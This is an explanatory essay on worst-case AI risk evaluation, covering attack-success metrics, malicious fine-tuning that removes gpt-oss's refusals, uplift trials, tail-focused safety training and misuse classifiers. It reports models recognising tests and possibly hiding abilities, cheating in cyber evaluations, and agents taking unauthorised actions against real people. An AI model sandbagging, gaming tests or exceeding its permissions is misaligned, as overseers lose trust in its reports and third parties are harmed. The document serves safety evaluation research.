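Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model did something forbidden. Let D(a) be the damage that attack a would make possible. After trying n attacks, a tester can report either of two figures:

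average result = [D(a₁) + D(a₂) + … + D(aₙ)] / n

worst result = the largest of D(a₁), D(a₂), …, D(aₙ)

An attack success rate is an average in which every success counts as 1 and every failure as 0, so an insulting poem counts as much as working instructions for a weapon. A tester can also lower the rate by adding weak attacks that fail, but this doesn't change the worst result, and real attackers have no reason to use weak attacks.

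A test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how far the two figures can diverge. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran it in July 2026 with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI (2026) gives these results:

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |
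| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Software flaws, out of 41, that the model turned into full control of the target | 0 | 20 on average |

On the benchmark with 41 flaws, which gives credit for partial progress, Kimi K3 scored 32%. That looks like about a third of the ability to break in, yet it never reached the gravest outcome. On the company network the average misleads in the other direction. Seventeen steps out of 32 sounds like half an attack, but one attempt in ten went all the way. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once 65% of the time. (One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%, so the 65% is only an illustration.)

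Evaluators often report pass@k, which *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines as the proportion of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts. This accounts for persistence but still averages over tasks, so it helps to break the results down by difficulty. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, the model's success rate on easy challenges was 63%, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group. A benchmark made up mostly of easy challenges would have suggested a large increase in danger.

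A few successes can be enough to show that a model has one of the most dangerous capabilities, because a model that has done something once is able to do it, whatever its average performance. When OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, the evidence included individual successes, such as taking over a computer through its web browser.

### How testers build a worst-case test

Testers first choose a path to severe harm and look for the points where most attackers would get stuck. For Astra, OpenAI considered malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. OpenAI's biology tests follow a threat through five stages, from the first idea to the release of a biological agent. The form of the test depends on the path chosen. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how the institute moved from public hacking puzzles to purpose-built simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, because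 the puzzles were too simple and rarely included defensive monitoring.

Testers need the expertise and equipment of a capable attacker. A generalist may not notice that an answer about laboratory work is dangerous, or may ask too vaguely to elicit a dangerous one. Specialists therefore write the questions, and engineers connect the model to tools such as a web browser and give it time and computing power for many attempts.

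Red-teamers also remove the refusals and switch off the filters, because a refusal can be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored about 0% on long written questions about biological threats because it always declined to answer. After OpenAI trained it to comply and improved its biology skills, it scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%. Separate tests are needed to find out whether the filters would have stopped an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI found in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber classifiers switched off, completed unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

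The next step is to measure uplift by comparing the model with existing tools. The baseline may be other models, human experts or people who have only a search engine.

Finally, experts judge what damage a real attacker could do with the result of a successful test, such as a written plan or a password stolen from a simulated computer. This is the least standardised step. Two experts can agree that a model gave a correct answer but disagree about whether it would have helped anyone.

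### The malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Developers of earlier open models had often estimated the danger by measuring how often the released version refused harmful requests. Refusal rates are a poor measure of what an attacker could do, because anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

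OpenAI therefore attacked its own model before release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call the method malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an adversary with technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of several million dollars, who could improve an existing model but not build one as good from scratch. They then took that role and fine-tuned the larger model with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system.

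In the first stage, the researchers rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests. It then refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. In the second stage, they tried to make the model as capable as possible in one dangerous field. For biology, they trained it to search the web while reasoning and gave it specialist datasets. Early trials had shown that it was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into published procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For cybersecurity, they trained a separate version on 264 hacking puzzles, gave it a command line and a browser, and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

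They compared the results with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High level, and with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The biology results were as follows.

| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |
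| Hard-to-find practical knowledge | 80% | Below | 1 point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above |

The baselines are not equally demanding. The 80% is the score of the experts' most common answers, while the two figures for errors are the scores of experts near the top of their group. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests, on which the fine-tuned model did, on average, about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

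Malicious fine-tuning achieved much less in cybersecurity. The model improved slightly on professional-level puzzles, by less than the margin of error, and finished three points below o3. Neither it nor any other model tested solved any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. Removing refusals did not help because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Its failures were mostly general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too soon.

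Wallace and colleagues also asked whether sheer persistence would be enough. Repeated attempts at the same puzzle tend to fail for the same reason, so they adjusted the usual formula for independent attempts:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success per attempt, and α measures how much a further attempt adds. With α = 1 the attempts are independent, and a smaller α means that retries help less. They estimated from the fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of some software for flaws, but probably not while trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

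### How the result entered the release decision

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company asked before release whether an adversary could raise the model to High capability in biology or cybersecurity. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even OpenAI's own training methods had not raised it to that level. OpenAI also asked whether the release would noticeably advance what open models could do in biology. It thought this unlikely because another open model already scored about as well on most tests. Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

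Three outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang) saw an early draft and some unpublished details. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers called highly urgent. This is more scrutiny than most open releases have received, but OpenAI still chose the adversary, the tests and the threshold, and made the final decision.

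The researchers did not maliciously fine-tune the other open models they compared with gpt-oss, so the comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's relative danger. A harder problem is that marginal risk depends on what others have just released. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss, which then seemed to add less risk than it had a few weeks before. If each new open model scored three points above the best existing one, each would seem to add little risk, but ten releases would raise the best score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend considering absolute risk too.

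The decision to release gpt-oss-120b was also permanent. Anyone who discovers a better way to train dangerous abilities into the model can apply it to the copies already downloaded, and Casper and colleagues put downloads from Hugging Face alone at more than three million a month. Bengio and colleagues point out that people can also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, a use that a capability test would miss.

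### How far later open models have moved

The conclusion that gpt-oss added little applied to the summer of 2025. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed the simulated company attack described above, which spans about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. OpenAI had tested gpt-oss on five different, mostly easier networks, and it solved none of them unaided. The results are not strictly comparable, but they clearly point to models becoming more capable of cyberattacks.

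AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how far open models trail closed ones on cyber tasks. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was mostly six to ten months. AISI cautions that these results do not predict whether open models will match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

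Cost has also become less of an obstacle. A long attack run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models they resembled. Safeguards did little to hinder the runs. When V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI asked again.

These figures probably understate what an attacker could achieve, because AISI made no special effort to bring out the open models' full abilities. They also cover only cybersecurity, not biology. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a worst-case assessment of an open model has to include malicious fine-tuning, and that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously under realistic tampering.

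### The laboratory trial

Benchmarks measure what a model can write, but making a biological weapon also takes hands-on work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help beginners with that work. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

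The participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They got safety training and a list of goals but no procedures, and had to work out which materials they needed. The core sequence was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that is not known to cause disease. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from.

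| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 76 | 77 |
| Completed the core sequence | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The group with models completed the core sequence 0.79 times as often as the group without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models may have cut the success rate to about a quarter of the rate without them, or raised it more than two and a half times, to about 17%. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed, about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

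Other measures suggest a modest benefit. Participants with models got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

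The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The preference for YouTube fits the idea that beginners lack practical skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading. By contrast, DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement from December 2025, says that models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. Both findings could be right, since help with one procedure does not guarantee success at a whole series of them.

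The models in the trial date from mid-2025 or earlier. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week, and the trial included no later models. Its results are the best public evidence about novices using that generation of models, but they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Why a null average can hide grave uplift

Even a much larger trial with the same result would not show whether a model helps a few people a great deal. Suppose that one novice in 50 has the patience and talent to turn a model's advice into certain success, and that the model makes no difference to the rest. The average success rate would rise only from 6.6% to about 8.5%. In a group of 77, that means six or seven successes instead of five, a difference too small to distinguish from luck. There is also a 21% chance that the group would contain no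 such person. If only one novice in 1,000 could benefit this much, there would be a 93% chance that the group contained none, even though a million users would include about 1,000 of them.

The average can also hide effects that cancel out. For example, a model might mislead beginners who cannot recognise a wrong answer and help those who can. Hong and colleagues looked for such differences and found none linked to reasoning ability, earlier biology experience or familiarity with models. However, they could check only the cell-growing task, the one core task that many people completed, and they would have missed differences in small subgroups.

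Attackers also differ from the volunteers, most of whom were undergraduates. The trial barred participants from studying the tasks outside the sessions, while an attacker could work for years, join up with others and learn to use a model more effectively. On the other hand, an attacker would need to find an equipped laboratory, obtain materials and combine the tasks into one project, none of which the participants had to do. The volunteers' success rate could therefore be lower or higher than a real attacker's.

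This explains why Hong and colleagues advise against using their result as an estimate of worst-case risk, but it doesn't show that grave uplift exists. To study the worst case more directly, researchers could choose the most promising novices, give them months and the newest models, and count how many get further than anyone in a similar group without models. Such a study would be expensive, and an ethics board might well object.

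### Tests give a minimum

A red team can try only some of the possible attacks, so the worst result it finds may be much milder than the worst possible one. Limited computing power causes part of this gap. The UK's AI Security Institute describes a model's ability as a curve that rises with the computing budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25% across seven benchmarks, and that newer models gained the most. A fixed budget therefore underestimates new models more than old ones and makes progress look slower than it is.

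Testers can respond by checking whether extra effort still improves the results. For gpt-oss, OpenAI tried training on worked examples and having the model choose among several possible next steps, and no method added more than four percentage points in cybersecurity. Taking the most common answer from many copies of the model did not help in biology. Such small or absent gains suggest that the testers are near the limit of their approach. Other approaches might still achieve more, and Wallace and colleagues name several, including more varied data, better tools and restoring the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

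The other remedy is a safety margin. A developer can act when a model comes close to a threshold, and test again when better methods appear. This works for a model on the company's own servers, but for open weights the margin must be large enough at release to cover every later improvement in fine-tuning.

### Models that recognise a test

When a model recognises a test, it may hide a dangerous ability as well as behave better. A capable agent can recognise a test without much difficulty. In April 2026, AISI placed one in a sealed test environment, and it identified the institute by name and inferred who one of the operators was. AISI considers test recognition the main limitation of its September result for Astra, which could be biased in either direction. A model might hold back because it suspects that somebody is watching, or attack more freely because it thinks the targets are fake.

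Malicious fine-tuning offers some protection against a model hiding its abilities. The training rewards success at the dangerous task, so a model that holds back gets less reward, and this should gradually remove the habit. The method works only if the model succeeds at least occasionally, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. It also doesn't show how the unmodified model would behave. To learn that, testers need to use realistic settings and examine closely what the model does.

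Reading the records also exposes the opposite error, where a model appears more dangerous than it is because it found a shortcut to the answer. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

### Whether the worst case is too unrealistic

Critics can fairly say that a test with no safeguards, a generous budget and no defenders may never match a real situation. AISI's newest cyber range, Zero Energy, simulates a well-protected company network with no planted route for the attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that, in results from December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, though AISI had expected the range to withstand every model released that year. The typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

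Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network had automatic protection but no security team, real users or cloud services, and that AISI had turned off one of Windows' defences for technical reasons. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI calls the result a minimum, which is true of what the models can do under those conditions but not of the damage they would do to a real company, because a good security team might have stopped them in the first hour.

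In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre accepts that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He still tells organisations to strengthen their defences now, partly because the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. His advice is sensible, since preparing too early does far less harm than preparing after an attack.

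Unrealistic test conditions weaken an alarming result more than a reassuring one. If a model fails with every safeguard removed and a budget of millions, most real attackers would probably fail too, and the generous conditions partly make up for attacks the testers didn't think of. OpenAI used its gpt-oss result in this way. After an alarming result, further tests are needed to find out what the attack depends on. In these, the developer restores the filters, adds human defenders or cuts the budget, one change at a time.

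Making a test more realistic can itself be dangerous. In an earlier AISI test, agents working on a security challenge had access to the live internet. AISI ran the challenge 122 times, and in ten runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations.

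## Training models to avoid the gravest failures

When red-teamers find a dangerous answer, engineers can train the model not to give it again. How well this protects against the gravest failures depends on what the training rewards. Most training rewards good average performance, but some newer methods give extra weight to the worst answers.

### How a good average can include a disaster

Developers usually shape a model's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and engineers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. Engineers then train the language model to maximise the average score the reward model gives its answers across many prompts. Each update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

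Suppose a more forthcoming style adds 0.01 points to each of 9,999 answers, but reveals something dangerous in the 10,000th and loses 50 points. The style gains about 100 points and loses 50, so training favours it. Rarer dangerous answers may never come up during training, in which case training does nothing to discourage them.

Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, scores harm separately from helpfulness. It makes answers as helpful as possible while keeping the average harm score below a limit. A limit on every possible answer would be stricter, but *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that this is hard to achieve with neural networks, so researchers settle for the average. Very safe answers can then offset harmful ones in the average, as Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*.

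### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean loss in the worst share α of cases. With α = 5%, one takes the worst 5% of outcomes and averages them. For a loss L, an equivalent formula is

CVaR = the smallest value, over all η, of η + (1/α) × average of max(L − η, 0)

The best η is the smallest loss in the tail. In the earlier example of two systems with 100 outputs each, the five worst outputs of System A have losses of 100, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so η is 1. Only the loss of 100 exceeds η, by 99, which is an average excess of 0.99 over all 100 outputs. The formula therefore gives System A a CVaR of 1 + 0.99/0.05 = 20.8. System B's five worst outputs each have a loss of 3, so its CVaR is 3.

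| Worst share α | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the ordinary average) | 1.09 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2.18 | 3 |
| 20% | 5.45 | 3 |
| 5% | 20.8 | 3 |
| 1% | 100 | 3 |

A is safer on average, but B is safer for any α below about 36%.

However, CVaR is still an average, so a disaster much rarer than α may barely raise it. If A's loss of 100 occurred once in 100,000 outputs instead of once in 100, the mean loss over its worst 5% would be only about 1.02, and A would again look safer than B. B would rank as safer only if α were below about 0.05%.

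### Fine-tuning on the worst answers

In ordinary RLHF, every answer in a batch contributes to the update. Chaudhary and colleagues keep only the lowest-scoring share α and discard the rest. The standard estimate of the update, which they simplify in practice, is

update ≈ 1/(αB) × Σ (Rᵢ − q) × gᵢ

where B is the number of answers in the batch, Rᵢ the score of answer i, q the score at the edge of the tail and gᵢ the change to the model that would make answer i more likely. The sum covers only answers that score q or less. Since Rᵢ − q is never positive, the update makes these answers less likely, and it pushes hardest against the worst.

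Discarding most of the batch makes the updates noisy. With α = 5%, a batch of 200 answers leaves ten to learn from. Even if the scores in the tail vary no more than the others, the random error is about 4.5 times as large as with the full batch, and a developer needs 20 times as many answers to get the same precision.

A model trained only on its failures may also never learn what a good answer looks like. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore start with a model already trained on good examples, use whole batches at first, and then gradually shrink the share of each batch they keep. A related problem affects training methods that score several answers to the same prompt against each other. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that the training signal can vanish on difficult harmful prompts, because when all the answers are equally bad, none is better than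 the group's average.

Chaudhary and colleagues' 2024 experiments mainly used GPT-2, which is very small by current standards. In one task, the model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative openings, the average sentiment score was −2.61 before fine-tuning, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after tail training. Scores varied by about 0.4 to 0.5 between training runs, so the size of tail training's advantage over ordinary RLHF is uncertain. The model also became slightly worse at predicting well-written text, with a perplexity of 47.4 instead of 44.3 (lower is better).

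*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained for different values of α. The table shows two models trained with Chaudhary and colleagues' method, one on the worst 10% of answers and the other on the worst 90%, which is close to ordinary training. Higher scores are better, and each task has its own scale.

| Task | Part of the test answers | Trained on the worst 10% | Trained on the worst 90% |
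|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | Worst 20% | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| | Worst 80% | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Avoiding harmful answers | Worst 20% | 8.48 | 5.57 |
| | Worst 80% | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| Avoiding toxic text | Worst 20% | −0.105 | −0.292 |
| | Worst 80% | −0.086 | −0.094 |

Tail training appeared to harm ordinary performance only on the film reviews, where scores varied by about 0.25 between runs. On the two safety tasks, it did at least as well on the broader measure. But those scores do not measure helpfulness, so a model that answered every question with a polite but empty reply could do well on them.

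Liu and colleagues also trained a single model whose α a developer can change after training. It nearly matched models trained separately for each value of α, and took about 8% longer to train than one of them. They recommend restricting who can change the setting, since a user could otherwise make the model less cautious. They acknowledge that no accepted rule exists for choosing α. The smallest α they used in training was 10%, which is far too large to isolate a failure that happens once in a million answers.

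### From an average limit to a tail limit

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, keep Safe RLHF's separate scores for helpfulness and harm but replace the limit on average cost. They sort the costs of a model's answers from lowest to highest, do the same for the model as it was before this training, and compare the two lists rank by rank. The developer decides how much weight each rank gets. One version counts only the worst 10%, which changes the constraint as follows:

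Safe RLHF: average cost ≤ τ

tail version: average of max(old cost − new cost, 0) over the worst 10% of ranks ≥ κ

Chittepu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, and trained it three times with each method. The model's average cost was about zero before training. They set τ to −10 and κ to 10, so both methods had to improve the average cost by about ten points.

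Before this training, 55% of answers were safe, compared with 93% after Safe RLHF and 97% after the tail version. The tail version lowered the harm scores of the worst answers, as intended, but its average harm score was higher than Safe RLHF's and its answers were less helpful. Another version gives some weight to all answers and the most to the worst. It also lowered the harm scores of the worst answers, and 96% of its answers were safe. It was about as helpful as Safe RLHF, with no clear change in the average harm score. Developers may therefore be able to reduce the worst harms without making answers much less helpful or more harmful on average.

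The cost model that guided the training also judged the answers, which weakens these results. Chittepu and colleagues ran a more independent check using HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in the training, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. It rated the tail version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts, more harmful on 24.9% and equal on the rest. The rates varied by about seven percentage points between runs, so the difference doesn't show a clear advantage.

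The constraint also does not count ranks where the new model is worse than the old one. A model that greatly improved most of the worst 10% of answers could satisfy it even if the few worst became more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues note that their guarantee holds only when there are no such reversals, and say that reversals typically fade as training proceeds.

### Safe-completion training

OpenAI has used a different method on a much larger scale. Its earlier models learned to answer a request in full if they judged it acceptable and to refuse it otherwise. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how easily wording could change the result. OpenAI's o3 model refused a blunt request for details on igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance, but answered when the same question was phrased as an engineering calculation.

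Safe-completion training judges the answer instead of the request. The model first studies examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without dangerous details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, one reward model scores the answer's helpfulness h and another its safety s, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s

An answer that follows the safety policy gets s = 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and a minor or borderline violation gets a score in between. Helpfulness includes giving reasons for a refusal or suggesting a safer course. The invented scores below show how this might work for a question about a dangerous chemical.

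| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete working instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The general explanation receives the highest reward. But if the user says they intend to hurt someone, OpenAI's policy is that the model should refuse, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

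Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two pairs of models. The controlled comparison used two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The other compared o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking, but those models also differ in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by nine percentage points on prompts with an unclear purpose and ten points on malicious ones. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on prompts with an unclear purpose and left it about the same on malicious ones.

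The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high).

GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers in total, so this share did not fall just because the model added mild failures to the same number of grave ones. The frequency of moderately or highly harmful answers must therefore have fallen by more than two thirds. It is unclear how much of this is due to the new training, since GPT-5 Thinking is also a more capable model. The controlled comparison shows the same shift towards milder failures, but also a small rise in unsafe answers to malicious requests about illicit activities.

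Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, broadly agreed with the automated grader. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 33% fewer answers as clearly unsafe when the model was trained to give safe completions rather than refusals in the controlled comparison, and 50% fewer for GPT-5 Thinking than for o3. They also found the safe-completion models' answers more helpful. These results favour safe completions over refusals, although non-expert reviewers may not recognise dangerous laboratory advice.

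The reward gives every definite violation a score of zero, whether it helps someone steal a car or start an epidemic, so severity affects the score only among milder violations. A single disaster also lowers the total reward by at most one point. A change that made 10,000 other answers more helpful by 0.001 each would outweigh it, gaining up to ten points. Training on many more of the most dangerous prompts can partly correct for this, but the objective is still the average reward across all prompts.

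Researchers have since developed the idea in different directions. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal but adds explanations and constructive alternatives. *Safety as a Budget* (2026), which trains models that answer questions about images, sets one limit on harmful answers and another on refusals, so the model can't become safe by refusing everything. Both limits apply to average rates, so a rare catastrophe and an equally rare minor violation could count the same.

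### Wrong severity labels

Tail training and severity-weighted rewards both depend on correct severity scores. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is grave, and the grader correctly gives it the worst score but gives the same score to 50 harmless answers. The worst-scoring 0.5% then contains 50 answers, at least 49 of them harmless, so the model would mostly learn to avoid harmless answers. In ordinary training these errors would be a small part of the total, but tail training concentrates on them. The opposite error is more dangerous, because a grave answer scored as mild never enters the tail.

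Better instructions and data can improve automated graders. *SAVeR²* (2026) finds that written scoring criteria bring an automated grader's scores closer to those of human annotators. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) tests whether reward models can order answers by severity, and attributes most of its improvement on this task to training examples that differ in severity. Neither result shows that graders can correctly rank the rarest and most technical dangers.

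Some definitions of severity require no judgement. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) deals with models that receive conflicting instructions from sources of different rank. It treats a violation as graver when the overridden instruction ranks higher and when the gap in rank is larger. This measure depends only on the ranks, but nobody has a comparable formula for harm to people.

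### Unseen cases and later fine-tuning

A model may behave well on its training prompts and still fail on new ones. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety training still suffers from severe overfitting, in which the model learns the examples too closely and does not apply the lesson elsewhere. Generalizing from chatbot to agent tasks may be especially hard. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that safety training may not carry over to complex tasks with tools. Attackers look for such gaps, which is one reason developers add external filters.

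Further training can also undo what the model has learned. *Safety Training May Persist* reviews earlier studies of chatbots, which consistently found that fine-tuning could easily remove safety training and that even harmless data could weaken it. In the paper's own experiments on agents, however, the safety gains lasted through later training for helpfulness, though that training was not meant to remove them. Training meant to remove safeguards, such as OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss, can end refusals almost entirely, and a developer that has published a model's weights cannot prevent it.

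## Classifiers that block the gravest uses

Safety training changes which requests a model will answer, but a cleverly worded prompt can still get around it. Developers therefore also run classifiers, which can block a dangerous answer even when the model would give it. Much of the public evidence on how well this works comes from Anthropic. Its classifiers now take little compute to run and are hard to defeat, but in June 2026 they blocked a question about what protein is.

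### How the checks fit together

An input classifier reads a request before the model answers. An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. A developer needs both because an attacker can make a question look innocent, but a useful answer still has to contain the dangerous details. Anthropic warns on its help page that its checks also cover files, web search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

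Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes offline monitoring, which checks conversations after they happen. It can be slower and more thorough than a live classifier because nobody is waiting for an answer. It can't stop the answer it examines, but it can reveal a new jailbreak. Engineers then have a model write many variants of the attack and retrain the classifier on them. Anthropic aims to do this within days or weeks.

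Staff also look at patterns across a whole account, because many odd questions together may be significant even if each means little on its own. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that Anthropic has banned some accounts and restricted other suspicious ones to older, weaker models. For its most capable models, Anthropic now keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests, and logs every time a person looks at the data.

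### Why the strictest filters cover few subjects

Making a biological weapon takes many difficult steps. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue that a model substantially helps a non-expert only if it answers most of the questions along the way, reliably and in detail. So they focus on universal jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. A filter designed to stop these jailbreaks can let single facts through. Anthropic says its filters are not meant to block the chemical formula of a nerve agent, which anyone can look up.

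Suppose a project has ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer on each. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use the same 60%, based on their most successful red-teamer, in a similar model that they call illustrative. A real attacker could do better by trying again or filling a gap from a textbook.

Few other kinds of misuse are as harmful as those these classifiers block and also involve such a long series of questions. Strict filters on every subject would also block far more harmless requests. Because harmful requests are rare, even a filter with a low error rate can block more harmless requests than harmful ones.

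### Rare requests and false positives

Suppose one request in a million is grave, and a classifier catches 99% of grave requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. For 100 million requests, the results would be:

| | Grave requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| Flagged | 99 | About 100,000 |
| Let through | 1 | About 99.9 million |

The classifier finds 99 of the 100 grave requests, yet only about one flag in 1,000 is correct. In general,

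share of flags that are correct = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

where b is the base rate (the share of all requests that are grave), c the share of grave requests the classifier catches and f the share of harmless requests it wrongly flags. Raising c from 99% to 100% would barely change the result. Cutting f to a tenth would raise the share of correct flags to about 1%.

Human reviewers cannot check this many flags. At two minutes each, 100,000 flags would take more than 3,300 hours. An account's history helps narrow them down. If errors are random, a person who sends 100 harmless requests has about a one in 6,500 chance of being falsely flagged three or more times, whereas someone who sends ten grave requests will almost certainly be flagged at least three times. In practice errors are far from random, because a virologist's ordinary questions look suspicious day after day.

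Another remedy is to look for grave requests only where they are likely to occur. If 1% of requests concern biology and all the grave ones are among them, the base rate within biology is one in 10,000. The same classifier, applied only to biology, would wrongly flag about 1,000 requests instead of 100,000, and about one flag in 11 would be correct. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out biology, then a second one that uses more compute to examine the content.

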